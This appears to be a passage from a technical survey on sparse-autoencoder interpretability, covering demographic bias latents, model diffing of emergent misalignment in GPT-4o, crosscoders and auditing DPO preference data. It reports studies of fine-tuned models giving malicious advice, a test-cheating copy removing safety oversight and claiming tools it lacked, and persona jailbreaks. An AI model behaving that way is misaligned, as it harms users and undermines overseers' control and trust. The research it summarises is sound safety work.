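| Gemma 3 12B | 73.2% | 69.5% |

These directions came from labelled examples and simple averages, not from the latents of a sparse autoencoder, so anyone who already suspects bias by race or gender can run the same test without a feature map. Researchers could still use a map earlier, to find an attribute that nobody had thought to vary. Karvonen and Marks did not try latents on the same task, so their success does not show that latents would have failed.

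### Removed bias and damaged models

An intervention can also close a gap by damaging the model's judgement. Suppose a model screens 1,000 invented pairs of résumés, 500 strong and 500 weak. The two résumés in each pair are identical except for the name, which signals group A or group B.

| Condition | Strong résumés invited (A / B) | Weak résumés invited (A / B) | Overall (A / B) | Pairs with only A invited | Pairs with only B invited |
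|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before ablation | 80% / 70% | 20% / 10% | 50% / 40% | 150 | 50 |
| Random latents ablated | 80% / 70% | 20% / 10% | 50% / 40% | 152 | 52 |
| Ablation that removes the bias | 75% / 75% | 15% / 15% | 45% / 45% | 10 | 10 |
| Ablation that damages the model | 45% / 45% | 45% / 45% | 45% / 45% | 200 | 200 |

The last two ablations both close the 10-point gap, leaving the model inviting 45 per cent of each group. But after the damaging one, the model no longer distinguishes strong résumés from weak ones. Changing the name also alters its decision in 400 pairs, up from 200, although the changes cancel out on average. An investigator should therefore compare the average rates and also check that the model still responds to qualifications and treats both members of a pair alike. The random latents show that not every ablation closes the gap.

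Karvonen and Marks also tested their edit in settings where the models were already unbiased, and it changed the average acceptance rate by at most 1.8 points. The MMLU scores are somewhat reassuring, but a model could do well on MMLU and still have become worse at reading résumés.

Veloso and Schütze (2026), in *GKnow*, show that a benchmark containing only stereotypes can make an ablation look like an improvement even when it also harms factual predictions. They compared stereotyped predictions, such as following "the nurse" with "she", with factual ones, such as following "the woman" with "she". In Llama 3.1 8B, they ablated the 50 neurons that contributed most to a set of stereotyped predictions. The average probability of the stereotyped answer fell from 67.7 to 47.0 per cent, but the probability of the factually correct answer also fell, from 91.5 to 79.9 per cent.

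Latents may separate the two better than neurons. Shan and Mueller (2025), in *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, asked Gemma 2 9B to assign race and gender labels to names, where the labels have correct answers, and to professions, where they express stereotypes. They measured bias by the distance between the model's labels P and a reference distribution R:

KL = Σ P(c) log(P(c) / R(c))

For race and gender, the score compares the model's labels with an even split. If the model labels nurses female 90 per cent of the time, the score is 0.9 log 1.8 + 0.1 log 0.2, or about 0.37 with natural logarithms. An even split scores zero, but a model that assigned labels at random would also score zero, which is why the test on names matters.

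Ablating the latents with the highest attribution scores on names reduced race bias in professions by 34.2 per cent and accuracy on names by 2.1 per cent. For gender, bias fell by 6.1 per cent and accuracy rose slightly. However, ablating latents that ranked highly by both attribution and correlation could increase race bias by over 95 per cent.

The same attribution method also failed when the model had to predict what education a profession requires. Bias, measured against US labour statistics, rose by 75.5 per cent because the model answered "bachelor's degree" far too often. Selecting latents by correlation reduced bias by 30.7 per cent. An investigator who tried only one method on one attribute could reach the wrong conclusion about whether latents can reduce bias.

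The choice of autoencoder matters too. *Tracing Stereotypes from Representation to Output in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) ablated stereotype latents from several collections of autoencoders. Ablating latents from Llama-Scope reduced bias by far the most, while ablating those from two multilingual collections barely reduced it.

### Racial associations in clinical notes

In *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, Ahsan and Wallace (2025) searched for latents related to race in hospital discharge summaries. They ran the summaries through two Gemma 2 models, max-pooled the latents, and trained a classifier to predict whether the patient was Black or White. Although only 4.3 per cent of the notes mentioned race explicitly, the most predictive latent alone distinguished the groups with an AUROC of 0.63 in the smaller model and 0.72 in the larger one.

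The latents' published labels were unreliable for medical text. One latent labelled "vehicle maintenance and repairs" was often active on text about heart valve replacements. Ahsan and Wallace therefore had a language model write new labels from clinical examples. Their "Black latent" was active on "African American" and on some conditions that are more common among Black patients, such as high blood pressure in pregnancy. It was also active on mentions of cocaine use, incarceration and gunshot wounds.

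They then tested whether the latent could affect decisions by strengthening it and asking the models whether patients were at risk of becoming belligerent. The share of "yes" answers rose by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger one. Strengthening latents for White patients changed the share by −1 and 9 points, respectively. None of the models' explanations mentioned race as a reason. The researchers chose the steering strength partly because it produced many "yes" answers, so we can infer little about ordinary use from the size of the effect, but the contrast between the two groups is still informative.

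Ablation worked in a simple task in which Ahsan and Wallace asked the models to invent a patient with a given condition and counted how often the patient was Black.

| Condition | Model | No intervention | Anti-bias instruction | Black latent ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cocaine abuse | Gemma 2 2B | 88% | 64% | 46% |
| High blood pressure in pregnancy | Gemma 2 2B | 85% | 71% | 52% |
| Uterine fibroids | Gemma 2 9B | 99% | 84% | 73% |

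For a more realistic test, they used matched pairs. They took real accounts of hospital stays, inserted either "African-American" or the equivalent for a White patient, and asked the model whether the patient was at risk of one of the same three conditions. They also used written scenarios in which every patient should receive pain medication. They measured the model's score for "yes" minus its score for "no". All five combinations of task and model showed a significant racial gap. On pain medication, the smaller model favoured Black patients and the larger one favoured White patients.

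Ablating all the latents identified as racial, seven in one model and nine in the other, had almost no effect. The gap for fibroids, originally 0.51, narrowed by 0.05, and the gap for high blood pressure, originally 0.18, narrowed by 0.03. The other three gaps did not change. Repeating the ablation at five layers did not help. Instructing the models not to make assumptions based on race reduced the gap in four of the five cases, though for cocaine abuse it overcorrected. Ahsan and Wallace suggest that race may be concentrated in a few latents for simple tasks but spread among clinical concepts in realistic ones.

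### Hidden differences behind equal decisions

In a matched-pair test, a model's activations can differ even when its outputs show no gap. Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, gave Gemma 3 12B 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications, each with one Black-associated and one White-associated name. The model approved 27.1 per cent of the applications with Black-associated names and 27.3 per cent of those with White-associated names. Only 22 pairs received different decisions, 12 favouring the White-associated name and 10 the Black-associated name.

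The average difference between the two groups' activations nevertheless grew from layer to layer. When the researchers multiplied this difference by 40 and added it at middle layers, nearly all of 32 approved applications with White names became denials. Steering in the opposite direction had much less effect. In Qwen2.5 14B, applications with Black names were instead easier to flip.

Tripathy and Buckmann conclude that a model can pass an audit of its decisions while retaining a bias that steering can bring out. As a placebo, they repeated the experiment using differences between names of the same race, which flipped far fewer decisions. But those differences were much smaller, so multiplying them by the same number produced weaker steering. A fairer placebo would match the steering strength. The experiment shows that greatly exaggerating the racial signal can change decisions, but the signal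 did not change them at its ordinary strength in the matched pairs.

The team also looked for race-related latents at four layers, using autoencoders with about 16,000 latents each, and found none. The information may be spread over many latents, or the autoencoders may be too small. Someone relying on the feature map would have missed a difference that a simple average revealed. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026), which studies how models represent expertise, likewise finds that behavioural tests often understate the distinctions inside a model.

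### Legitimate uses and proxies

The main objection to removing an attribute is that a model may need it. A patient's sex affects which diagnoses are possible, and some conditions are more common in one racial group than another. A medical model that ignored these facts could make worse decisions for the patients the intervention was supposed to protect. For this reason, Ahsan and Wallace reject demographic parity, the requirement that race not affect a model's rate of positive answers, as a general goal in medicine. But they considered race irrelevant to their realistic tasks, in which the model had to judge evidence about one patient.

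The usual reply is to remove the attribute's influence only where it should not matter. Shan and Mueller's goal is for a feature to have no effect on tasks where it is irrelevant and to keep its effect where it is relevant. An edit made while the model runs suits this goal, because an operator can apply it to hiring and leave it off for medicine. Someone must still decide which uses of the attribute are legitimate, and a single medical conversation may contain both legitimate and illegitimate ones.

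Bias can also arise through proxies, which are details that carry information about an attribute without naming it, such as a college, a neighbourhood or a style of writing. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) cites earlier work showing that hiring tools can disadvantage a group even when their inputs exclude protected attributes. A test that changes only names cannot detect the effect of such proxies, because it holds every other detail constant.

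Researchers can vary the proxy instead. Karvonen and Marks removed the names from résumés and added membership in an alumni group from either a historically Black college, such as Howard or Morehouse, or a mostly White one, such as Georgetown or Emory. Models favoured candidates from the historically Black colleges. Editing the models' activations along a race direction found from other data largely removed this gap, which suggests that the models had inferred race from the college. However, the colleges also differ in prestige and other ways, and an alumni group is an unusually clear signal of race.

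Subtler proxies are harder to remove. Shan and Mueller found that the latents with the most influence on stereotyped predictions responded to formal and technical language, not to explicit mentions of race or gender. Ablating these latents may reduce bias, but the model also needs them to process technical résumés. Ahsan and Wallace see the same difficulty in medicine. If race is mixed in with clinical concepts, an investigator still has to work out whether each active concept is a proxy for race, although the feature map was meant to show this.

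## Comparing a model before and after training

Most of the experiments on hallucination and bias examine a single finished model. They can show that a failure depends on a latent, but not when the model acquired the failure. To find out, researchers compare a model before and after a stage of training and look for latents whose activity has changed, a method they call model diffing. In the best-known case, a team at OpenAI used it to study why a short round of training on bad advice made GPT-4o broadly malicious.

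### Ranking latents by how much they change

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, began by running the same prompts through both versions of the model and using one sparse autoencoder to turn the activations into latents. For each latent they calculated

changeᵢ = average of fᵢ in the new version − average of fᵢ in the old version

and ranked the latents by the result. They then steered with the top candidates. A latent that helps to cause the new behaviour should produce it when strengthened in the old version, and reduce it when weakened in the new one. Finally, they read the texts that most activated the latents that passed this test.

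The ranking saves computation, because testing one latent by steering requires the model to write a set of answers and another model to grade them. OpenAI's autoencoder had 2.1 million latents, so the team steered with only the 1,000 whose activity had risen most.

Using one autoencoder for both versions makes them easy to compare, but assumes that training mainly changed how active the model's features are, not which features it has. Wang and colleagues trained their autoencoder on the base model of GPT-4o, which had only learned to predict text. They expected the autoencoder to stay accurate after fine-tuning, a short extra round of training on chosen examples, but thought longer training might require other tools.

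### Bad advice and broad misbehaviour

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests paired with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect they called emergent misalignment.

Wang and colleagues reproduced the effect and extended it to advice on eight subjects, including health, law, car maintenance and mathematics. For each subject, they had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions, each with a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. One question was about getting nosebleeds after using a sauna. The obviously wrong answer was to spend more time in the sauna, and the subtly wrong one was to take a daily aspirin beforehand.

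The team fine-tuned separate copies of GPT-4o on each set of answers and asked every copy 44 open-ended questions. A grading model counted an answer as misaligned if it showed an intent to harm or control people, or promoted illegal or unethical acts. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers, and training on correct advice did not cause misalignment. For four of the subjects, copies trained on wrong advice gave misaligned answers 56 to 71 per cent of the time, compared with about 20 per cent for the copy trained on insecure code. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) gives an example from a copy trained on wrong advice about cars. When asked for ten ways to make money quickly, it began with robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

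The effect also appeared in a version of GPT-4o without safety training, and in the reasoning model o3-mini when reinforcement learning rewarded it for wrong answers. Because reinforcement learning gives a model only a score and no malicious text to imitate, Wang and colleagues took the o3-mini result as a hint that the model already represented such behaviour and that training had strengthened it.

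### The toxic persona latent

The team steered GPT-4o with each of the 1,000 candidates at a fixed strength and kept the 40 that produced the most misalignment. They then tuned the strength for each one, allowing at most 10 per cent of answers to be incoherent, and studied the ten strongest. The five with the largest effects were:

| Latent | Rank by change on the 44 questions | Rank by change on training examples | Misaligned answers when strengthened in GPT-4o |
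|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic persona | 10 | 58 | 57% |
| Sarcastic advice | 89 | 73 | 43% |
| Sarcasm and satire | 31 | 45 | 38% |
| Sarcasm in fiction | 55 | 47 | 23% |
| "What not to do" | 340 | 795 | 15% |

In ordinary text, the "toxic persona" latent was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, such as war criminals and fictional villains. In conversations with the chat model, it was most active on jailbreaks, especially those that ask the model to play a character with no rules. The latent's peak activity within a prompt separated these persona jailbreaks from other jailbreaks with an AUROC of 0.93.

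Weakening the latent reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned copies, almost eliminating it in the copy trained on insecure code but not in the one trained on wrong legal advice. The rise in the latent's activity also distinguished every misaligned copy from every aligned one in the main experiment.

Wang and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o learned to imitate many kinds of speaker from its original training text. Training it on bad advice would then strengthen its imitation of a bad character who is likely to give such advice, along with that character's other bad habits. They tested one part of this explanation by strengthening the original model's toxic persona latent and measuring how well the model then predicted the training answers. Its predictions improved on every set of wrong answers and worsened on almost every set of correct ones. Training on bad advice can therefore improve the model's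 fit directly by strengthening the latent.

The latent does not explain everything the copies did. When the researchers strengthened it in GPT-4o, the model recommended illegal acts in 54 per cent of the relevant tests, but its score for factual errors was zero, compared with 89 per cent for the copy trained on obviously wrong mathematics. Strengthening the latent for sarcasm and satire raised the factual error score to 22 per cent. No single latent reproduced the full behaviour of any copy.

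### Warnings during training

The team also trained copies of the model on mixtures of good and bad answers. The toxic persona latent became noticeably more active when only 5 per cent of the answers were bad. Misaligned answers did not appear until the proportion of bad answers reached about 25 per cent for health advice and 75 per cent for code. Wang and colleagues propose monitoring such latents as an early warning, but an alarm at 5 per cent would be of debatable use, since those copies still passed the evaluation.

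A copy that the team trained to cheat on programming tests provides better support. It also scored zero on the 44 questions, and the latent was again more active in it than in a copy trained on honest solutions. This time, further tests found problems. The cheating copy removed safety oversight in 46 per cent of test scenarios, compared with 23 per cent for the honest copy, and more often answered as if it had used tools it did not have.

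An alarm based on the toxic persona latent would miss some problems. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on human-written answers, even good ones, sometimes made it both incoherent and mildly misaligned, but the latent was barely active in the resulting models.

Wang and colleagues had an easier task than most investigators, such as auditors given a model with a secret flaw, because they already knew what the fault was and had questions that brought it out. To see how much this mattered, the team ranked the latents again using only examples from the training data. The toxic persona latent and the three main sarcasm latents stayed in the top 100, as the table shows, but two of the ten latents dropped out of the top 1,000. An auditor could perhaps have noticed the main latents by reading 100 labels, but would still have needed a way to test what those latents did.

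### The same search in open models

A project in Anthropic's fellowship programme had begun a similar search before OpenAI published its results. *Finding "misaligned persona" features in open-weight models* (2025) describes experiments on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, fine-tuned on bad medical advice. Using a slightly different method from OpenAI's, the researchers took the average activation just before the model begins its answer, subtracted the original model's average from the fine-tuned model's, and compared the result with each latent's direction.

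The search found latents for an evil persona, psychological manipulation, sarcasm and fictional villains. Ablating ten latents chosen by hand from one layer of each model significantly reduced misaligned answers while keeping the text coherent. Some misaligned answers remained, so other parts of the model must also have contributed to them.

The project also trained a version of each model on good medical advice. In Llama, the ten latents also became more active in this version, though less than in the one trained on bad advice. Some of the increase therefore came from fine-tuning in general, or from training on medical advice. An investigator who could compare only the original model and the faulty one would have attributed all of the increase to the fault.

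### Latents that became less active

Training can also cause a fault by weakening helpful latents. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* examines the 1,000 latents whose activity fell most after training on bad advice. Many of the influential ones concern answering questions or giving sensible advice.

The latent whose activation fell furthest is most active on clear, instructional web pages and, in conversations, on the marker that opens each of the assistant's replies. Strengthening this "assistant persona" latent in the misaligned copies worked better than strengthening any other latent. Misaligned and incoherent answers each fell below 1 per cent in every copy.

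Weakening these assistant latents in the original GPT-4o usually did little to misalign it, whereas the toxic persona latent could both misalign the original model and repair the misaligned ones. OpenAI concludes that the toxic latents drive misalignment while the assistant latents protect against it. However, the researchers chose the toxic latents for their ability to misalign the original model and the assistant latents for their ability to repair the misaligned ones. Wang and colleagues warn that this may explain why the assistant latents are better at repairs. It could also explain why they are worse at causing misalignment.

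The repair may not reverse what training did. A strong enough assistant persona might override a toxic one and improve the answers, even if the assistant persona's decline had caused none of the misalignment. More training can also repair the model. Fine-tuning the copy trained on insecure code on just 120 examples of secure code nearly eliminated its misaligned answers. Fine-tuning it on correct health advice instead worked almost as well, but left the toxic persona latent more active than it had originally been.

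### Why a change in activity is not a cause

Nine latents increased in activation more than the toxic persona latent, and none of them was among the ten that most affected misalignment. Fine-tuning changes a model's subject matter, tone and format as well as its faults, and each change can make latents unrelated to the fault more active. For example, a model trained on wrong advice about cars may have a more active latent for car repair.

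The ranking can also leave out real causes, because only the 1,000 candidates are tested and a latent whose activity barely changed may not be among them. Such a latent may still have a large effect on the answer, particularly if training altered how later layers use it.

*Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025) ranks latents by their estimated effect on the bad answer, using a form of attribution that needs only the faulty model.

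Suppose the model has written a bad answer C to some prompt. Let L = −log p(C), which is small when the model considers C likely. At one token of the prompt, the activation is a. The latent's direction is d, with length 1, so the part of the activation along the latent is a · d. To ablate the latent, the method replaces that part with its average over many prompts, ā · d. This moves the activation by

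Δa = −((a − ā) · d) d

For a small move, the change in L is approximately the gradient g, which gives the sensitivity of L to each coordinate of the activation, multiplied by the move:

ΔL ≈ g · Δa = −(g · d)((a − ā) · d)

A positive value means ablating the latent would make the bad answer less likely. One gradient calculation gives this estimate for every latent.

A latent could score highly because it makes any fluent answer more likely. The researchers therefore take a good answer C′ that the model has written to the same prompt and subtract its score. The activations on the prompt are the same in both cases, so only the gradients differ:

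attribution difference ≈ ((a − ā) · d) × (h · d)

Here h is the gradient of log(p(C) / p(C′)), which measures how strongly the model prefers the bad answer C to the good answer C′. The final score is an average over the prompt's tokens and many pairs of answers.

An invented example shows how the two rankings can disagree:

| Latent | Activity before training | Activity after training | Change | Activity above average | Sensitivity, h · d | Attribution difference |
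|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car repair | 0.5 | 4.5 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| Contempt | 1.8 | 2.0 | 0.2 | 1.5 | 0.6 | 0.9 |

"Car repair" ranks first by diffing, but "contempt" ranks first by attribution. The estimate of 0.9 means that ablating "contempt" would reduce the odds of the bad answer over the good one by a factor of e^0.9, or about 2.5.

The estimate is poor where the gradient changes quickly. If a latent is so strong that the model already gives its answer a probability near 1, reducing the latent slightly makes almost no difference, so the gradient is near zero, even though removing the latent altogether might change the answer. Averaging the gradient over several strengths, as Marks and colleagues did for SHIFT, reduces this problem.

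### What attribution found

Dupre la Tour and Mossing first tested the method on a model that had become broadly misaligned after training on inaccurate health information. They collected 35 pairs of aligned and misaligned answers and took the 100 latents with the largest attribution differences. Many had directions close to those of words such as "outrage", "fraudulent" and "hacker". For the second test, they used 148 pairs of answers and a model that sometimes endorsed a user's beliefs when it should not have.

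In each test they also took the 100 latents whose activity differed most between the faulty model and a separate aligned one. They steered with this set and with the set chosen by attribution, and had GPT-5 grade the results. The attribution set contained more latents that could reduce the fault in the faulty model or produce it in the aligned one, and its average effect was larger. Attribution therefore found effective latents that the activity comparison missed.

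The same latent, which Dupre la Tour and Mossing call the "provocative" feature, ranked first by attribution in both tests. It was most active on emotionally charged political writing, and strengthening it led to aggressive, incendiary answers. In the aligned models it raised misalignment by 53 per cent and undesirable endorsement by 40 per cent, more than any other latent in either set. A map arranged by subject would give little reason to connect political rhetoric with agreeing too readily with a user.

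Attribution requires examples of the fault, so investigators cannot use it to find faults that nobody has seen. It also cannot show when the model acquired the latents it identifies, because it uses a single version of the model. To find both what produces a bad answer and which training stage is responsible, an investigator could use attribution to choose latents in the faulty model, then check their activity and influence in the earlier version.

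### Factual errors from training on new facts

Comparing more than two versions of a model can show whether a latent changes steadily as the suspected cause increases. *MoRFI* (Dimakopoulos, Cohen and Konstas, 2026) used this approach to study hallucination. Earlier work had found that fine-tuning a model on facts that are new to it makes it worse at recalling facts it already knows.

The researchers used Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B, with short questions such as where a place is or who someone married. They first tested which questions each model could already answer correctly. For each model they then made seven training sets of equal size, with 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100 per cent unknown facts, and trained on each set for several lengths of time. Accuracy on new questions fell as the proportion of unknown facts rose, and fell further with longer training. The models had not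 been trained to decline to answer, so the researchers counted every wrong answer as a hallucination.

MoRFI (Monotonic Relationship Feature Identification) looks for latents in the model's middle layer whose average activity rises or falls steadily across the seven versions. To exclude trends that depend on a few questions, it resamples the questions 1,000 times and keeps only latents whose changes rank among the 1,000 largest every time. Between 160 and 713 latents passed in each direction. Dimakopoulos and colleagues then used these latents to steer the version trained longest on unknown facts alone.

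| Model | Accuracy after training on known facts | Accuracy after training on unknown facts | Accuracy with the best latent steered | Share of the difference recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33.3% | 17.8% | 23.8% | 39% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 36.0% | 19.1% | 22.7% | 21% |
| Mistral 7B | 31.9% | 15.7% | 21.9% | 38% |

The researchers tuned the steering on these questions, but the average gain was almost as large on 10,481 other questions. Steering with latents that had not changed with the training mixture mostly lowered accuracy. The version trained on known facts had correctly answered 72 to 87 per cent of the questions that the best latents corrected. This suggests that many of the facts were still in the model and that training had made them harder to retrieve.

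Dimakopoulos and colleagues also ranked latents by the simple difference between the two extreme versions. Only 18 to 41 per cent of MoRFI's latents were on these lists, and five of its twelve best were missing. Most of the highest-ranked latents that MoRFI had rejected did not improve accuracy when the researchers steered with them. MoRFI's best latent usually beat the best rejected one, but the comparison favoured MoRFI because its latent was the best of hundreds, while the rejected one was the best of 40 in each test.

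The steering did not simply reverse the effects of training. In Llama and Mistral, the best latent had become less active as the proportion of unknown facts rose, and weakening it further improved accuracy. If its decline had caused the errors, strengthening it should have helped. The steering changes were also two to four times as large as the shift in average activation between the two extreme versions. Many of the corrected answers were names of countries, and two of the best Llama latents concern places, so some of the gain may come from better guesses about countries. Dimakopoulos and colleagues accept that their results do not show how the forgetting happened.

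### Crosscoders

An autoencoder trained on the old version of a model may have no latent for something that the new version has learned. A crosscoder, which researchers at Anthropic introduced in 2024, avoids this by learning one set of latents from both versions together. Each latent j has a single strength fⱼ on a given text but a separate direction for each version:

rebuilt base activation = Σ fⱼ dⱼ(base) + a fixed vector
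rebuilt chat activation = Σ fⱼ dⱼ(chat) + another fixed vector

If a latent's base direction has zero length, the crosscoder uses that latent only to reconstruct the chat model's activations. Researchers interpreted these latents as concepts that chat training had added.

*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) showed that many of these latents are not specific to the chat model. The sparsity penalty increases with the length of both directions, so dropping a small direction can lower the total loss even though it increases the reconstruction error. Suppose a concept has strength 1 and contributes a vector of length 0.3 to the base activation, and that the penalty is 0.6 per unit of length. Dropping the base direction adds 0.3² = 0.09 to the reconstruction error but reduces the penalty by 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18. Training therefore sets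 the direction to zero, and the concept looks new although the base model already had it. In a related fault, other latents reconstruct the same concept for the base model, so one shared concept looks like two.

To detect both faults, Minder and colleagues measure how well a supposedly chat-only latent fits the base model's activations. They find the multiplier β that gives the best fit to each model and compare the two:

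ν = β(base) / β(chat)

A value near 0 means the latent really is specific to the chat model, and a value near 1 means both models have it. Separate versions of the test cover the crosscoder's reconstructions and its errors. In a standard crosscoder for Gemma 2 2B, most of the 3,176 chat-only latents failed.

Replacing the penalty with a limit on the number of active latents largely solved the problem. The improved crosscoder had chat-specific latents for questions about the model's own feelings, false statements by the user and several kinds of refusal. To test whether these latents matter, the researchers added them to the base model's activations and passed the result through the rest of the chat model. At the start of each answer, the half of the latents with the most chat-specific directions closed 50 per cent of the gap to the chat model's predictions, compared with 6 per cent for the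 other half.

The reconstruction errors still contained much of the difference between the models, especially later in the answers. A crosscoder also cannot distinguish a new concept from an old one that has become active in different situations. This matters for emergent misalignment, where training seems to change when an existing toxic persona is active rather than create a new one.

*Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) describes a crosscoder for narrow fine-tuning. In models with emergent misalignment, it found two latents that the base and fine-tuned models did not share. Strengthening one of them made the base model strongly misaligned. Weakening the same latent in the fine-tuned model reduced misalignment, but the effect was smaller.

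### Faults that both versions share

Comparing versions of a model can tie a behaviour to a stage of training, which no experiment on a single model can do. The evidence is strongest when researchers repeat the stage without the suspected cause, as Wang and colleagues did by training on correct advice. Without this control, researchers can tell that the behaviour appeared during that stage, but not which part of the stage caused it. Finding the responsible examples takes a separate analysis of the training data.

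The comparison can miss a fault that was already present in the earlier version. Before any of the experimental fine-tuning, OpenAI's version of GPT-4o without safety training gave misaligned answers about 7 per cent of the time. In around half of these, it recommended suicide to someone asking about an ordinary problem. Fine-tuning on harmless human answers raised the rate to between 17 and 19 per cent. Comparing the model before and after that fine-tuning might show what made the fault worse, but Wang and colleagues think the fault came from the earlier training that taught the model to answer every request.

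If Kalai and colleagues are right, a model can learn to invent birthdays even earlier, while it is first learning to predict text. The base model and the chat model would then both have the fault, and the latents behind it might hardly differ. Investigators could instead compare versions saved during that first stage of training, if the developer kept them, but almost every latent may be changing then.

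## Reading training data through a model's features

The training stage that introduced a fault may involve hundreds of thousands of examples. To narrow the search, researchers run the training data through a language model and record which latents each example activates. They can then look for unwanted patterns, sometimes before anyone has trained a model on the data. In the largest study of this kind, researchers predicted fairly well how a model's features would shift during training, but they could only partly prevent several of the faults they found.

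### Describing a dataset by its latents

Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, ran each text through a "reader" model, Llama 3.3 70B, and max-pooled its latents, keeping each latent's highest activation across the text. This turns a text of any length into a list of about 65,000 numbers, nearly all of them labelled. An ordinary text embedding is also a list of numbers, but people cannot tell what any single number means. The reader can be a different model from the one that wrote the texts or the one that will train on them.

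To find unexpected patterns, they looked for latents i and j that appear in the same texts more often than chance would explain. They measured this by normalised pointwise mutual information:

NPMI = log( p(i, j) / (p(i) p(j)) ) / −log p(i, j)

Here p(i) is the share of texts in which latent i is active, and p(i, j) is the share in which both are. The NPMI is 0 for unrelated latents and 1 for latents that always appear together. If two latents are each active in 2 per cent of texts and both are active in 1 per cent, the NPMI is log 25 / log 100, or 0.70. The researchers then set aside pairs with similar labels, such as "dog" and "pet", because those correlations are obvious.

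They applied the method to 10,000 examples from the data used to fine-tune Tulu 3, an open model based on Llama 3.1 8B. Questions that activated latents for mathematics, lists and LaTeX (a typesetting language) tended to have answers that activated latents for hope. When the researchers read the examples, they found mathematical answers containing the phrase "I hope it is correct". They then wrote new questions and found that Tulu 3 had learned to use the phrase. It tended to do so when a problem had several parts and involved a character, sometimes even when the problem was about coding. Meta's chat version of Llama 3.1 8B never used the phrase.

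The phrase came from a formatting instruction that the dataset's creators had given to the model that wrote the answers. Jiang and colleagues could therefore trace a harmless quirk from the finished model to its training examples and then to their source. Few diagnoses go back this far, but an exact phrase is much easier to trace than a tendency to give false answers.

### Preference pairs and DPO

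Developers often shape a chat model's behaviour with preference data. Each example contains a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected answer. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a way of training on these pairs that makes the chosen answer more likely relative to the rejected one, using the model's starting point as the baseline. For each pair it computes

Δ = log( p(chosen) / p₀(chosen) ) − log( p(rejected) / p₀(rejected) )

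loss = −log σ(βΔ)

where p is the probability that the model now gives an answer, p₀ is the probability it gave before DPO, β is a constant, and σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. At the start Δ is 0, so σ is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. Suppose training doubles the probability of the chosen answer and halves that of the rejected one. Then Δ is log 4, and with β = 1 the loss falls to 0.22.

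This formula doesn't include the reason one answer was better. If the chosen answers are usually more accurate but also contain more bold text, the model can reduce its loss by becoming more accurate, by using more bold text, or both. Unlike ordinary fine-tuning data, preference data pairs a chosen answer with a rejected answer to the same prompt, which makes it well suited to analysis by latents. Subtracting one answer's latents from the other's removes much of what they have in common, such as the subject, and leaves the differences that DPO will reinforce.

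### Testing latents on 260,000 pairs

In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) used this idea to audit Dolci, an open dataset of about 260,000 preference pairs. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on Dolci's example conversations, trained an autoencoder with about 65,000 latents on the resulting model, and ran both answers of every pair through it before starting DPO.

The study comes from Goodfire, which has a commercial interest in the result. *Predictive Data Debugging*, its announcement of the study, says the company is building the method into Silico, its product for developers who train models. The study also depended on an unusually open training process. Ai2 (2026), the non-profit institute that made Dolci and the Olmo models, had published the individual answers, intermediate versions of its models, the training recipes and an evaluation suite. Outsiders could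 not repeat the work on a model whose developer keeps these private.

A single behaviour may involve many latents, so Bhalla and colleagues grouped latents that tend to be active together into 814 clusters. They then sorted the preference pairs into 512 groups by the concepts that appeared in either answer, regardless of which answer was chosen. The next step looks for differences between the answers within each group, so sorting by those differences would have made it circular.

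For each preference pair and each cluster of latents, they computed

u = (latents active only in the chosen answer − latents active only in the rejected answer) / latents in the cluster

counting a latent as active if it responded to more than 1 per cent of the answer's tokens. They compared the average of u inside a group of pairs with the average over all the other pairs:

z = (average inside − average outside) / √(s²ᵢₙ/nᵢₙ + s²ₒᵤₜ/nₒᵤₜ)

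Here s² is the variance of u, and n is the number of pairs. Comparing with the other pairs, instead of with zero, accounts for general differences, such as chosen answers being longer.

Suppose a cluster contains ten latents related to refusing. In one pair, the rejected answer is a refusal that activates six of them, and the chosen answer activates none, so u is −0.6. If u averages −0.30 over a group of 400 such pairs and −0.02 elsewhere, with a standard deviation of 0.4 inside the group, z is about −14. An investigator would predict that training on this group would make the model refuse less.

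The 512 groups and 814 clusters give about 417,000 combinations to test. At the usual 5 per cent threshold, about 21,000 would look significant by chance. Bhalla and colleagues therefore split the data in half and kept only combinations whose effects had the same sign in both halves. This check is weak on its own, because a meaningless effect passes it half the time. They also ranked the combinations by the smaller of the effects in the two halves, which is a better safeguard.

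A separate search started from the prompts. It grouped latents that were active on similar prompts, then compared the chosen answers to those prompts with the rejected ones. This can distinguish data that rewards refusing dangerous requests from data that also rewards refusing harmless requests for advice.

### What the R² of 0.9 means

To check the predictions, the researchers ran DPO and compared the model's answers to prompts from Dolci before and after. For each cluster of latents, the prediction was the difference in activity between chosen and rejected answers in the data. The outcome was the change in the cluster's activity between the model's old and new answers. The predictions accounted for about 90% of the variation in outcomes (R² = 0.9, or a correlation of about 0.95).

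The figure applies to clusters of latents, so it does not mean that the method predicts nine out of ten changes in behaviour. Goodfire's announcement, however, presents the result as predicting which behaviours DPO will strengthen or weaken. The same autoencoder supplied both the predictions and the outcomes, so a change that it cannot represent would not lower the score. The prompts also came from the training data, which is an easier test than unfamiliar prompts. Some of the accuracy may reflect broad changes in formatting and tone, which simple counts of bold text or stock phrases might also predict.

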